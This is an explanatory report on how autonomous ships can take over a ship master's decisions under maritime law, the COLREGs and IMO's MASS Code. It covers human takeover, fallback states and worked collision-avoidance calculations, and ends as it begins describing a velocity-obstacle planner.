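# Replacing a ship master's judgement with written or learned decision rules, and keeping autonomous ships consistent with one another and with manned ships

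## What a ship's master decides, and what the law expects

A ship's master, whom passengers usually call the captain, commands the ship and is responsible for its safe operation. The master answers for navigation, the people and cargo on board, and any pollution, and makes the final decision when these conflict with one another or with the schedule. An autonomous ship, officially a maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS), can to a varying degree operate independently of human interaction. Its builders have to write the master's decisions in advance as rules, train a computer to make them, or leave them to a human, who may work in an office ashore. How hard this is depends on what a master decides and how much of it the law leaves to the master's judgement.

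### The office of master

On a long passage the master rarely steers, and officers take turns on watch. The master approves the route, writes standing orders for the watch, and takes charge in person when things get difficult. The standing orders include how close another ship may come before the officer must call the master. In a fire, a flood or an engine failure, the master decides whether to call for help, run for shelter or abandon the ship.

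The authority behind these orders is very broad. *Job Description Master* (2025), an operator's internal document, makes the master responsible for crew, cargo and vessel and calls the master the "ultimate authority on board the ship". It also makes the master the owner's direct representative, who must protect the owner's interests and whose decisions usually bind the owner. The manual of the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution, which runs research ships, describes the master's authority at sea as "supreme and overriding".

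A master's duties to keep the ship safe and to act for its owner usually agree, but they conflict when the safe choice costs money. The charterer, the firm that hires the ship, may want it to berth tonight when the master thinks the wind is too strong. Legally, the master's decision prevails.

### Where the discretion comes from

The strongest wording is in regulation 34-1 of chapter V of the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), the main treaty on ship safety. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the text in *Resolution MSC.153(78)* (2004), and it took effect on 1 July 2006. Under the regulation, the owner, the charterer, the operating company and "any other person" may not stop or limit the master in making or carrying out any decision that is necessary, "in the master's professional judgement", to keep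 people safe at sea and protect the marine environment.

The test is the master's own professional judgement, not the owner's view of what would have been prudent. The regulation restrains the people around the master but does not release the master from other law, such as the rules on collisions. It covers only safety and the environment, so the choice of port or cargo stays a commercial matter until it becomes dangerous. It joins life and the environment with "and", without ranking them. On a plain reading, "any other person" would include a software supplier whose system refused a master's order in an emergency.

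*Master's discretion* (Knowledge of Sea, 2024) explains that another SOLAS provision protects the master's decisions on the ship's security in similar terms, including decisions to refuse cargo.

The second source is IMO's *International Safety Management (ISM) Code*, mandatory under SOLAS since 1 July 1998, which obliges each shipping company to run its ships through a documented safety management system. Under section 5.2, this system should contain "a clear statement emphasizing the Master's authority". The company should also establish that the master has "the overriding authority and the responsibility to make decisions" on safety and pollution prevention, and may "request the Company's assistance as may be necessary". IMO (1989) had already placed "the overriding responsibility for the safe operation of the ship" with the master in its earlier guidelines.

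Section 7 of the ISM Code also requires the company to draw up procedures, plans and instructions, with checklists where appropriate, for key operations on board. A manned ship, one on which people on board make the navigation decisions, therefore already runs largely on written rules, but section 5.2 gives the master the authority to set them aside.

Article 94 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) requires the flag State, the country where a ship is registered, to ensure that the ship is "in the charge of a master" and officers with suitable training in subjects such as seamanship and navigation. That wording does not specify where the master must be.

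Article 98 obliges the flag State to require its masters to help anyone they find at sea "in danger of being lost" and to go as fast as they can to people in distress. The master owes this only "in so far as he can do so without serious danger" to the ship, its crew or its passengers. *(No) Help in Sight*, a paper on unmanned ships and rescue, cites an Italian court in Agrigento that held the duty to rescue too fundamental for States to set aside even by treaty.

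The Cranston Inquiry's *Legal Framework* (2025) notes that article 98 binds States, so the duty reaches the master through SOLAS and national law. The British statute *Assistance at sea* places part of that duty on the master personally. After a collision, each master must, so far as possible without danger to their own ship and people, give the other ship whatever help is practicable and stay until sure that it needs no more.

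These texts leave the master to judge what counts as serious danger, whether the ship can take people aboard in a heavy sea, and whether a nearer ship makes the detour pointless. SOLAS requires masters who decide in special circumstances not to respond to enter their reasons in the logbook, according to the British Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MGN 610 MF Amendment 1*, which explains the SOLAS rules for British ships. If they had already answered the call, they must also inform the rescue authorities. A machine that decided not to respond to a distress call would have to produce the same kind of reason.

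In practice, masters are not always free to use the authority the law gives them. CHIRP, a British charity that collects confidential safety reports, published a report about short-sea ships whose charter contracts required them to berth on the starboard side whatever the wind, tide or current. Ships were damaged in manoeuvres unsuited to the conditions, masters who asked for extra tugs faced an "inquisition", and the contracts provided for the removal of masters who refused. This is a single reporter's account, but the International Group of P&I Clubs' *Guidance notes for videos*, written for the insurers that cover most shipowners' liabilities, also acknowledges that some masters hesitate to use their authority for fear of repercussions. A system trained on what masters did is therefore likely to learn from some decisions made under this pressure.

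### The collision regulations

The COLREGs are the 1972 international regulations for preventing collisions between ships. Most encounters between two power-driven ships in sight of each other fall into one of three situations.

- **Head-on:** both ships turn to starboard (right) and pass port side to port side.
- **Crossing:** the ship that has the other on its own starboard side keeps clear and, if it can, avoids crossing ahead.
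- **Overtaking:** the overtaking ship keeps clear.

When two ships' courses cross or one ship overtakes another, the ship that must keep clear is the give-way vessel. The other is the stand-on vessel, which must at first keep its course and speed. This is also a duty, so the term lawyers once used for the stand-on vessel, "privileged", is misleading. When fog prevents the ships from seeing each other, a separate rule applies and neither is the stand-on vessel.

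Under Rule 8, any action to avoid a collision must, if the circumstances admit, be "positive, made in ample time" and show due regard for good seamanship, the unwritten standard of competent practice. A change of course or speed must be "large enough to be readily apparent" to the other ship, by eye or on radar. A series of small changes is therefore poor practice, even when it would keep the ships clear of each other. Under Rule 16, the give-way vessel should also, so far as possible, take early and substantial action.

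*Rule 17* sets out the stand-on vessel's duties in stages. At first it must keep its course and speed. It may manoeuvre once it becomes apparent that the give-way vessel is not taking appropriate action, and it must manoeuvre once the ships are so close that the give-way vessel can no longer prevent a collision alone. A power-driven ship that acts early in a crossing should not, if circumstances allow, turn to port for a ship on its own port side. The give-way vessel remains bound to keep clear throughout. The permission to act early was new in 1972, and the US Coast Guard (1973) told American mariners that it would let the stand-on vessel manoeuvre somewhat sooner than the old rule did.

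Rule 2 qualifies all the other rules. In the text printed in the Irish Statute Book, paragraph (a) provides that nothing in the rules excuses the neglect of a precaution required by "the ordinary practice of seamen, or by the special circumstances of the case", so a ship can follow every other rule and still be at fault. Paragraph (b) requires due regard to all dangers and to special circumstances, including the limits of the ships involved, which "may make a departure from these Rules necessary to avoid immediate danger". Because the danger must be immediate, a master cannot rely on this exception merely because another manoeuvre is more convenient. But the rule does not list the special circumstances, and a list would hardly be possible.

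### How much one crossing leaves open

In open water and clear weather, ship A steers north at 15 knots (nautical miles per hour). Ship B is 6 nautical miles east and 5.6 nautical miles north of A, and steers west at the same speed. A has B on its starboard side, so A gives way and B stands on.

Navigators describe such a meeting by two numbers. The closest point of approach (CPA) is the smallest distance the ships will reach if neither changes course or speed, and the TCPA is the time left until then. With **r** for B's position relative to A and **v** for B's velocity relative to A,

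TCPA = −(**r** · **v**) / |**v**|²  and  CPA = |**r** + **v** × TCPA|.

Here **r** = (6, 5.6) and **v** = (−15, −15), which gives a TCPA of 0.387 hours (about 23 minutes) and a CPA of 0.28 nautical miles (about 520 metres). A would pass ahead of B. The table shows the effect of different turns by A. For simplicity, it assumes that A turns at once and both ships keep their speed.

| A's turn to starboard | Minutes before the original CPA | Closest distance (nautical miles) | Ship passing ahead |
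|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.28 | A |
| 10° | 23 | 0.43 | B |
| 30° | 23 | 1.85 | B |
| 30° | 12 | 0.82 | B |
| 30° | 6 | 0.28 | B |

A 30-degree turn at the start opens almost two miles between the ships. With the same turn at six minutes, they pass as close as they would have with no turn, but with B in front. The 10-degree turn is early but small, so B's officer might not notice it.

The COLREGs specify who gives way and, in general terms, how, but they give no figure for any of the columns. The master of A has to decide whether 520 metres is a risk of collision, and the answer may differ between an empty ocean and a harbour approach. "Ample time" could mean 20 minutes or 12. If there is a shoal or a third ship to starboard, A may do better to slow down than to make the obvious turn.

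The master of B has a harder decision, because it depends on what A's officer intends. With 12 minutes left and no action from A, the master must judge whether it has become apparent that A will not act, or whether A's officer is about to turn. If B waits, the margin shrinks. If B turns to port just as A makes a late turn to starboard, both ships head into the same water, which is the accident the restriction on port turns is meant to prevent. If A has lost its steering, or B is too deep to leave the channel, Rule 2 becomes relevant and the standard answers may no longer hold.

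Experienced officers resolve most of these points without much thought. They know how a given type of ship usually behaves in a given strait, and they can see whether the other ship has begun to turn. The designer of an autonomous ship has to decide each one in advance or supply a method for deciding it.

### Written rules and learned policies

A written rule is a decision rule that people set down in advance as conditions, thresholds and actions. For example, a rule might require ship A to turn at least 30 degrees to starboard if another power-driven ship is crossing from starboard with a CPA below 1 nautical mile and a TCPA below 20 minutes. A would then hold the new course until the other ship is past and clear. In the crossing above, A would turn about three minutes after the start, and the ships would pass about 1.6 nautical miles apart.

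Anyone can read such a rule, dispute the 20-minute figure and check whether the software obeyed it. But the rule doesn't cover the shoal or the third ship. Whoever writes it must add a condition for each and decide what happens when two conditions apply at once. The list will never be complete, because Rule 2 requires ships to allow for any special circumstances.

A learned policy is a mapping from situations to actions that a computer obtains by training. The input might be the chart and the positions, courses and speeds of all ships nearby, and the output a new course or speed. Developers can train the policy to imitate crews on recorded voyages, or train it in simulation, where the program tries many manoeuvres and a score rewards the good ones. Nobody has to choose the figure of 20 minutes, because the timing comes from the examples or the score, and it can vary with the traffic in ways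 that no one would have thought to write down. However, the policy contains no written rules to inspect. If its training included no ship with failed steering, it may respond to one sensibly or absurdly, and its developers may not know which until they test it.

Real systems combine written and learned rules. A learned image recogniser may identify a fishing boat on camera, and written rules then classify the encounter and choose the turn. Or a learned policy may propose a manoeuvre, which a written check rejects if it would bring the ship too close to land. Even a system trained entirely in simulation has a written part, because people wrote the scoring rule used to train it. A useful question for a supplier is therefore which decisions each part makes and what happens when their outputs conflict.

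### The MASS Code and the ships now sailing

At its 111th session in May 2026, IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), in effect from 1 July 2026. The code applies to cargo ships under SOLAS chapter I that have autonomous or remotely operated functions, where the flag State finds the existing instruments impracticable or insufficient. It excludes high-speed cargo craft, warships and government ships on non-commercial service. The code is non-mandatory and uses "should" throughout, but SOLAS and the other binding treaties still apply in full. It gives autonomous ships no privilege over conventional ones, provides that they should comply with the COLREGs, and keeps a human master responsible for each of them. It is technology neutral, so it does not prescribe either written rules or learned policies,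 although written rules more easily meet its principle that software should be transparent and explainable for all decision-making.

The mandatory code is due to enter into force on 1 January 2032, according to the timetable in IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). The committee will first re-establish a working group at its December 2026 session to plan an "experience-building phase", in which governments try out the non-mandatory code. Work on the mandatory code is to follow in 2028, with adoption by 1 July 2030. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026) gave 2028 as the earliest date for mandatory status, but IMO's schedule has the code still being drafted that year.

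Few autonomous cargo ships are in service. In May 2026 the IMO said that the number of fully crewless or remotely operated ships was limited, but that a growing number were in successful trials. The best-known ship to have run by itself is the Chinese container ship Zhi Fei, which The Maritime Executive credits with the first fully autonomous end-to-end container voyage. The Norwegian container ship Yara Birkeland, intended to sail without a crew, entered commercial service in 2022 with people on board.

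Ships called autonomous differ in how much their software decides. The IMO code divides navigation into planning the voyage, maintaining situational awareness, avoiding collisions and groundings, and following the route. Any of these may be autonomous while people handle the rest, and the master approves the voyage plan even when software has drawn it up. A voyage like Zhi Fei's is good evidence that software can take a container ship from one berth to another, but much weaker evidence of how it would handle a distress call or a stand-on vessel that turns the wrong way, because a single voyage may include neither.

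## Deciding which decisions stay with a human

Before writing rules or training a policy for an autonomous ship, designers have to list the decisions a master makes on a voyage and assign each one to software, an operator ashore or the master. Most decisions are too large to assign whole and have to be divided. In a cargo hold fire, for example, sensors will probably detect the heat before any person does, but a person may be the better judge of whether to flood the hold with gas when a technician could be inside.

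IMO's MASS Code therefore works at the level of individual control actions, which it defines as acquiring information, analysing it, making a decision or carrying it out. An "agent", which may be a human or software, performs or supervises the action. The ship's documents should state which agent has each function, who supervises it, and whether that agent is on board or in a remote operations centre. Such a centre is away from the ship and lets people operate some or all of the ship's functions. The designers set out these allocations for normal, abnormal and emergency situations in a task allocation summary, which should be detailed enough for the flag State to judge the operators' workload.

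*Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (2025) describes a range of involvement for an operator ashore, from monitoring, through strategic control (instructions to the whole fleet) and shorter-term tactical control, to direct control of one ship's functions. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) distinguishes supervisors who follow the incoming information and decide whether to step in from those who stand by until the system signals that it needs help. An operator who only stands by will not catch a mistake that the software has failed to detect, so a task allocation should state which kind of supervision it relies on.

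### One coastal voyage, decision by decision

The table gives an example allocation of decisions for an overnight coastal voyage by a container ship with nobody on board and its master in a remote operations centre. The code does not prescribe this allocation, and others would also work.

| Situation | Acquires information | Analyses it | Decides | Acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyage plan | Software | Software drafts, remote operator checks | Master | Software |
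| Routine collision avoidance | Software | Software | Software, with a remote operator watching | Software |
| Departure from a collision rule | Software, sending images ashore | Software and remote operator | Master if time allows, otherwise software from a list of approved manoeuvres | Software or remote operator |
| Distress call | Software and remote operator | Remote operator | Master | Software steers, remote operator runs the rescue equipment |
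| Fire | Software | Software finds the fire, remote operator checks for people | Master | Remote operator |
| Loss of connection | Software | Software | Software, from a plan the master approved | Software |

The voyage plan is the easiest case, because the master can study it for hours before departure. Under the code, the navigation system should not be able to use or change the plan until the master has approved it and verified that it is correct. The system may deviate from the planned track within limits that someone has to set, and it should alert the master if conditions call for a larger deviation. For example, it can make a short turn to avoid a fishing boat without approval, but it needs approval to divert to a sheltered bay.

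Software handles routine collision avoidance because a ship on a busy coast may meet dozens of others in a night, and a master who had to approve every turn would soon do so without thinking.

The decision to depart from a collision rule is the hardest to allocate. The danger has to be immediate, which leaves the least time for the decision that needs the most judgement. Carey (2017) points out in *All Hands off Deck?* that a human reacts more slowly than an automated system and may see the danger too late to intervene. The table therefore allocates the decision by the time available. For instance, the software might refer the problem to the master if there are at least ten minutes to act, and otherwise choose from manoeuvres the master had approved in advance. In the second case, the master exercises judgement when approving the manoeuvres, hours or months before anyone knows the circumstances.

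A distress call usually leaves more time, and the duty to respond belongs to the master personally. Under the code, the ship should have its own rescue plan, equipment that people can use safely without a crew, and somewhere for survivors to shelter and talk to the operations centre. Carey had expected that a shore operator could do little more than alert others. Carey suggested equipping crewless ships with liferafts holding food, water and first-aid kits, and noted that such a ship might be able to help in conditions too dangerous for a manned one.

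The code calls for separate means of detecting and confirming a fire, and for a warning on board before the extinguishing system discharges. A fire confined to one compartment should not make the operators lose control of the ship unless that compartment is directly linked to the controls. Designers who decide what to leave to a human by interviewing masters about their normal work are likely to miss events like fire. In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues asked 47 qualified masters why officers usually called them to the bridge, and nobody mentioned fire. It came up only when the researchers asked about the most stressful call of each master's career.

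When the connection fails, no human ashore can make decisions for the ship, so the master has to approve what it will do by itself before departure.

### What the code asks of the master

Under IMO's code, one human master is responsible for the ship in every mode of operation and has the means to intervene. The master may be on board or in a remote operations centre. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one should be responsible at any moment. A master taking over should first have time to become familiar with the ship and its situation.

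If crew or other people are on board, the master should be on board too. Read literally, this rule would cover survivors the ship has just picked up, but a master ashore could not join them. Under the code's chapter on rescue, survivors would evidently deal with the operations centre instead.

Elsayed, a captain, argued in *MASS*, written before the code was adopted, that any ship carrying people should keep a master on board. The main reason given is that masters are careful about leaving port in bad weather when they will share the consequences. Elsayed adds that a trial with a master on board is no less autonomous, because the master can leave the system alone until something goes wrong. The code's rule largely follows this advice for ships with people on board, but when a ship sails with nobody on board, the people making its decisions are not at risk. Carey similarly worries that an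 agent ashore, who will not sail with a dangerous container, may give in more easily to pressure to accept it. Neither author measures the effect, and Elsayed calls for more research on it.

Under the code, operators should also have "ample time and sufficient information" to understand the situation before they take control. They should be able to override the navigation system from anywhere they can control navigation. The override should be simple, work independently of that system and take effect immediately.

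It is hard to give a person both immediate control of a ship and enough time to decide what to do. A switch can transfer the steering in a second, but the person may need minutes to learn what is around the ship, and a hasty order could be worse than the software's choice. An override on shore also fails when its connection to the ship fails, even if it is independent of the navigation software.

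### Could software be the master?

The argument for a software master starts from functional equivalence, the idea that a role meets legal requirements if it is competently filled, regardless of by whom or from where. Carey applies this idea to crewless ships. In the English case *Hong Kong Fir Shipping*, a ship's seaworthiness depended on the competence of its crew rather than the crew's size, so Carey infers that the safe number of people on board could in theory be zero if there were competent operators ashore. British law defines a master to include "every person (except a pilot) having command or charge of a ship", which Carey considers wide enough to cover a shore operator.

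Carey cites a survey of legal definitions in which a master is always a natural person, but still holds a program that navigates a ship to the standard of an experienced shipboard master. A supporter of software masters would argue that a program meeting that standard has charge of the ship in every practical sense, though it would not be a master under those definitions.

The reply is based on the UNCLOS articles on qualified masters (94) and rescue (98). Article 94 also puts the master under the flag State's jurisdiction. In *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, da Luz interprets the article as being about qualified and effective control of the ship, which would allow a master to work ashore.

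A program is much harder to fit into the same articles. A State could perhaps certify software as "qualified", since the drafters had no reason to consider the possibility. But British law, for example, makes it a criminal offence for a master to ignore certain distress calls, and a court cannot punish a program. It could punish the owner instead, but then the owner would have the master's duty and the ship would have no master.

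Comité Maritime International (2024), an association that promotes uniform maritime law, told IMO that some legal systems, including those derived from the Napoleonic Code, accept that an object can be at fault. The 1910 convention on collisions likewise refers to the fault "of the vessel". The association sees no reason in principle why a court there could not find a navigation system at fault, provided it is clear who pays. It expects a remote operator to have a similar legal status to a conventional master or watch officer, whatever the job title. It is less sure who should pay when the connection to the ship fails, because the owner may not have been able to foresee the failure or even choose the communication system.

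For ships under the MASS Code the dispute has a practical answer. Software may be an agent, but the master is human.

A person assigned to command a ship may not be able to do so. Da Luz calls this danger a "capability gap", in which the master has the responsibility without the information, time, authority or means to meet it. For example, a master ashore could be formally in command but receive an alert 90 seconds before a collision, with a blurred camera image and no explanation of what the software has tried.

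da Luz suggests judging the arrangement by whether the master gets intelligible information, has time to use it and stands in a clear line of authority, and whether investigators can later reconstruct what happened. For the last of these, the code provides for keeping records for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct automated decisions. A designer can apply the same conditions to each entry in the voyage table that names the master. If nobody can say what the master will see and how long the master will have, the decision belongs somewhere else, or the ship needs a different design.

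Carey predicted that the master's duties would scatter among the owner, the shore operator and agents in port, and warned that standards would slip if no single person remained answerable. The code avoids this by keeping one master. But a master in another country cannot inspect a damaged container on the quay, so other people will do some of the work the master is answerable for.

Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, raises a different objection, based on an advanced draft, and questions whether any function can really be autonomous if the code requires human oversight. The adopted text defines autonomous equipment as able to determine control actions without human intervention "under specified conditions". A ship can therefore avoid collisions by itself in open water and still have a master. But the code also provides that the people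 in charge should always be able and prepared to take over, so no function is entirely free of human supervision. Friedman's objection to the word is fair, and a shipowner who takes "autonomous" to mean that nobody needs to be on duty has misread the code.

### Leaving the operational envelope

The operational envelope is the stated set of conditions and limits within which an autonomous ship may operate. These include sea area, wind, visibility, traffic and connection quality. IMO's model document gives an example of a traffic limit: no more than "X" ships within six nautical miles, where the applicant chooses X.

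Suppose that a ship's envelope requires a working radar and that the ship runs into fog. Events might unfold as follows.

1. The fog blinds the cameras. Each system has its own operating limits, which the code calls its operational design domain, and it should detect when it has left them. The radar still works, so the ship remains inside its envelope in a "degraded state" and carries on.
2. The radar fails, and the ship leaves its envelope. The system alerts the remote operators. A good system will have warned them earlier, when the radar began to deteriorate.
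3. An operator works out what is happening and takes over if that would help.
4. The ship enters a fallback state, a predefined state for when it cannot stay within its envelope. It might slow down and steer away from the coast, and it should stay in that state until it can return to normal operation.
5. If the fallback state does not contain the problem, the operators activate a contingency plan, such as calling a tug and warning nearby ships.

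The takeover and the fallback may overlap. The ship should not wait for an operator before entering the fallback state, because the operator may be busy or the connection may be down. Under the code, a ship is in an "unsafe state" when it is outside its envelope, has not reached a fallback state and could have an accident as a direct result. Failure to enter a fallback state should itself trigger an alert.

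*Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) implements a small version of this sequence from the draft code. Its system raises an alert, carries out one short, cautious manoeuvre from a set of approved options, and lets an operator take over with a joystick at any time. It never changes the voyage plan, because that would need the master's approval.

### How long a takeover takes

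Experiments with highly automated inland vessels suggest that a takeover lasts more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios (Shyshova et al., 2024, cited in Christensen et al.). That figure is closer to a minimum than to a value to design for.

Wróbel and colleagues asked masters of manned ships how long they needed to reach the bridge and understand the situation after being called. A master asleep in a cabin is in some ways like a remote operator, because the ship runs without the master until somebody calls. The masters' estimates averaged 2.9 minutes in an emergency and 6.1 minutes for a routine call, and the longest were 10 and 30 minutes. More experienced masters did not give shorter estimates.

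The researchers also asked how much time there was to deal with the problem. The average was 10.3 minutes for the most recent emergency call and 8.1 minutes for the most stressful one. In the stressful cases, the masters took 3.1 minutes to get ready, which left about five minutes to act.

These are recollections from a small group, and only 37 of the 47 answered every question. The times include the walk to the bridge, which an operator at a desk would not need to make, but a master on the bridge can look out of the window and question the officer who called. In the most stressful cases, 27 of 37 masters found the officer's handover effective, but only 18 said the same of the bridge alarms. A remote operator may have only the alarms. An alert for an autonomous ship should therefore state, as a good officer would, what is wrong, how much time is left and what the ship is about to do.

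The earlier crossing, in which ship A must keep clear of ship B, shows the effect of the delay. Suppose A's software sends a request for help 12 minutes before the closest point of approach, and the operator then orders a 30-degree turn to starboard. As before, the calculation assumes that the ship turns at once.

| Delay before the turn | Closest distance (nautical miles) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.82 |
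| 20 seconds | 0.79 |
| 3 minutes | 0.55 |
| 6 minutes | 0.28 |
| 10 minutes | 0.09 |

A delay of 20 seconds hardly matters at this range. After six minutes, as the earlier table showed, the turn gains nothing. After ten minutes, the same turn brings the two ships within about 170 metres of each other, so an operator who carried out the textbook manoeuvre would make things worse. The software should request a decision earlier, or have its own manoeuvre ready for when the operator's time runs out.

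Takeovers also go wrong for reasons other than timing. In a review of 100 studies, Zhang and colleagues found that unsafe human actions cluster in handovers and emergencies, and a system that calls a human only in an emergency makes the handover happen during the emergency.

### One operator, several ships

Much of the saving from autonomous ships depends on one shore crew looking after several of them. In *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner*, Krogness describes how Norwegian developers intend to do this. In normal operation, the crew sees only the most important information from each ship. When one ship has a problem, the screens switch to a full view of it, and if several have problems at once, another shore crew takes over some of them. Practice still lags behind this plan. In July 2026, the electric vessel Marit, built to cross the Oslofjord without a crew, still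 had two people on board while it awaited final approval.

In a controlled study by Veitch and colleagues (2024), operators performed worse when they supervised three vessels than when they supervised one. Whether they had 20 or 60 seconds to respond also affected the outcome, and they did worse without a decision-support system. Christensen and colleagues, who report these results, knew of no published demonstration that one operator can reliably supervise several vessels in realistic conditions. Their own system is meant to help operators do this, but they tested it with one vessel.

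If each ship in a group of three needs a human 5 per cent of the time, and the ships' problems are unrelated, two or more will need one simultaneously about 0.7 per cent of the time, or ten minutes a day. In a group of ten, this rises to about 8.6 per cent, or two hours a day. But real problems are often related, because fog, a storm or a failed satellite link can affect every ship in an area at once. The neighbouring shore crew may then be just as busy.

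IMO's code sets no limit on the number of ships per operator or per master. A centre that runs several ships should have a separate manning document for each and a joint plan for its watches, approved by every flag State concerned. Adding a second ship to a centre approved for one may mean reviewing the original assumptions. Under the code, the master and dedicated operators should also be able to take control during an emergency until it is over. A realistic staffing plan therefore has to keep a second master available, because a master responsible for three ships would have to hand the other two to someone else, who would need time to learn their situations.

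### Choosing a fallback state

Stopping can leave a ship in danger, although it is often the safest fallback for a car. A loaded cargo ship may travel a mile or more before it stops, and once it is slow, its rudder has little effect and it drifts with the wind and current. If it drifts at one knot towards a shoal a mile downwind, it will reach the shoal in an hour.

Stopping can also mislead other ships. In the crossing above, suppose A turns 30 degrees with 12 minutes left, expecting to pass behind B. B, the stand-on vessel, then loses its connection and stops after another 1.6 miles. It now lies on A's new course, and A has to manoeuvre again.

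Anchoring prevents drifting only where the water is shallow enough and the seabed holds the anchor. The anchor may damage a cable or pipeline, and an anchored ship can block a narrow channel. The anchor can also drag, which is one of the reasons masters gave Wróbel and colleagues for being called to the bridge. Under the code, it should be possible to release the anchor remotely or autonomously in a fallback state, but the code does not specify when to use it.

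A stand-on vessel in open water should at first hold its course and speed, but a give-way vessel should not, and on a coastal route no ship should do so for long. At 15 knots a ship covers 2.5 miles in ten minutes, which may take it past the point where it should have turned for a headland.

Sometimes the right choice depends on a flag showing that divers are in the water, or on a fire aboard a boat ahead. Systems that consider only positions and speeds cannot tell these situations from ordinary ones. Christensen and colleagues therefore had a vision-language model, an AI model trained on images and text, choose among safe paths drawn on the camera picture. In tests on 40 harbour scenes, its choices agreed better with human judgements than those of simple rules such as holding position or keeping course, and it kept the vessel farther from fires. Models that answered in under ten seconds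 interpreted the scenes nearly as well as slower ones, and the whole sequence worked in a live harbour run.

This is good evidence that a fixed fallback ignores information a person would use, but the test was small and relied on a single camera. The vessel also had thrusters that could hold it in place, which many cargo ships lack. A ship at 15 knots travels about 77 metres in ten seconds.

A ship needs more than one fallback state over a whole voyage. The code allows several, and its record form has space for what triggers each one and the order in which to try them. On the coastal voyage, a ship that loses its connection in a traffic lane might continue along the lane more slowly, with its collision avoidance still running. Near the port, it might turn back to a waiting area where the designers have checked the depth and the seabed. If the steering has failed as well, it may have to anchor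 wherever it can.

The COLREGs continue to apply in each case. Other ships must generally keep clear of a ship that is "not under command", meaning that exceptional circumstances prevent it from manoeuvring as the rules require. Some writers have proposed giving crewless ships this status routinely, but Carey rejects the idea because the courts have reserved the status for ships disabled by damage or a breakdown. A ship that loses its connection might qualify if it cannot manoeuvre safely without a human. It would then have to display the proper lights or shapes by itself, so that other ships know to keep clear.

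## Writing the decision rules in advance

Before software can handle routine collision avoidance, a programmer has to turn the COLREGs into instructions a computer can carry out. The rules were written for people, who can look at another ship and judge that it is too close. The programmer has to replace that judgement with a measurement and a limit. A typical program detects the other ship, calculates how close it will come, classifies the encounter, works out which ship gives way, chooses a manoeuvre, checks it and later returns to the route.

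### One crossing, step by step

Own ship, the ship running the program, is at (0, 0) and steers north at 16 knots. Another power-driven ship, 6 nautical miles east and 5 nautical miles north of own ship, steers west at the same speed. The weather is clear and the water is deep.

The program first needs the other ship's position, course and speed. *Autonomous Collision Avoidance at Sea* (Burmeister and Constapel, 2021) surveyed 48 methods. Most of those that named their sensors used radar and the Automatic Identification System (AIS), over which ships broadcast their own details by radio. Most methods used the closest point of approach (CPA) and the time to it (TCPA) to decide when to act.

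Here the other ship's relative position is **r** = (6, 5) and its relative velocity is **v** = (−16, −16). After t hours the ships are |**r** + **v**t| apart. The square of that distance, |**r**|² + 2(**r** · **v**)t + |**v**|²t², reaches its lowest value at

TCPA = −(**r** · **v**) / |**v**|² = 176 / 512 = 0.344 hours, or 20.6 minutes.

Putting this time back into the distance gives

CPA = |**r** + **v** × TCPA| = |(0.5, −0.5)| = 0.71 nautical miles.

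Own ship will therefore pass ahead of the other, about 1,300 metres (0.7 nautical miles) away. The program does nothing if own ship's safety domain is a circle with a radius of 0.5 miles, but it has to act if the radius is 1 mile. The decision also depends on the measurements. If the other ship were really steering 273 degrees instead of 270, the CPA would be 0.50 miles, right at the edge of the smaller domain.

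The same test has a geometrical form that helps with choosing a manoeuvre. The velocity obstacle is the set of all velocities for own ship that would bring the other ship inside the safety domain if neither ship then changed course or speed. For a domain of radius R, with **a** as own ship's velocity and **b** as the other's,

VO = { **a** : |**r** + (**b** − **a**)t| < R for some t ≥ 0 }.

The ships are 7.81 miles apart, so the other ship's domain, a circle of radius R miles, spans a cone that extends arcsin(R / 7.81) to each side of the line between them. The angle is 7.4 degrees for a 1-mile domain and 3.7 degrees for a half-mile one. Own ship's velocity relative to the other ship points 5.2 degrees off that line, inside the wider cone but outside the narrower one. To leave the cone, own ship has to choose a velocity that moves the relative velocity past one edge, and the COLREGs usually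 determine which edge.

The 1-mile domain determines whether own ship must act, and the programmer sets a TCPA trigger to determine when. The table shows how far apart the ships are at four possible triggers, and how far own ship must then turn to starboard to keep them 1 mile apart. As before, it assumes that the ship turns at once.

| TCPA trigger (minutes) | Distance between the ships (nautical miles) | Turn needed |
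|---|---|---|
| 18 | 6.8 | 29° |
| 12 | 4.6 | 43° |
| 6 | 2.4 | 85° |
| 3 | 1.3 | 161° |

The late turns are so large because own ship was going to pass ahead of the other ship. A turn to starboard first reduces that passing distance to zero, and only then opens up distance behind the other ship. At three minutes, own ship would have to turn almost all the way around.

Next the program classifies the encounter. The other ship is 50 degrees to the right of own ship's bow, and own ship is 40 degrees to the left of the other ship's bow. This is a crossing, and own ship gives way because the other is on its starboard side. In fog the separate rule for restricted visibility would apply, and the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright (2020) points out that this rule depends on what a human can see. Two ships are not "in sight" of each other just because an infrared camera detects one through fog, so the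 software has to estimate what a person could see.

Suppose the program acts at 18 minutes and tries a 30-degree turn to starboard. Own ship would pass behind the other at 1.07 miles, just outside the domain. The program checks the new track against the chart and recalculates the CPA for every other ship nearby. If the track fails either check, the program tries a larger turn or a lower speed.

Returning to the route needs the same calculation. If own ship turned back north after five minutes, the ships would pass about 200 metres apart, much closer than if it had never turned. Own ship has to hold the new course for more than 14 minutes before turning back north is acceptable. About 11 minutes after the first turn, the other ship moves from own ship's starboard bow to its port bow. A program that reclassified the encounter every second could then relabel own ship as the stand-on vessel,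 so the program has to store own ship's original role until the danger is over.

### A planner built on velocity obstacles

Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026) turn these steps into a complete planner in *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation*. The team comes from Texas A&M University and the American Bureau of Shipping, which sets technical standards for ships and inspects them.

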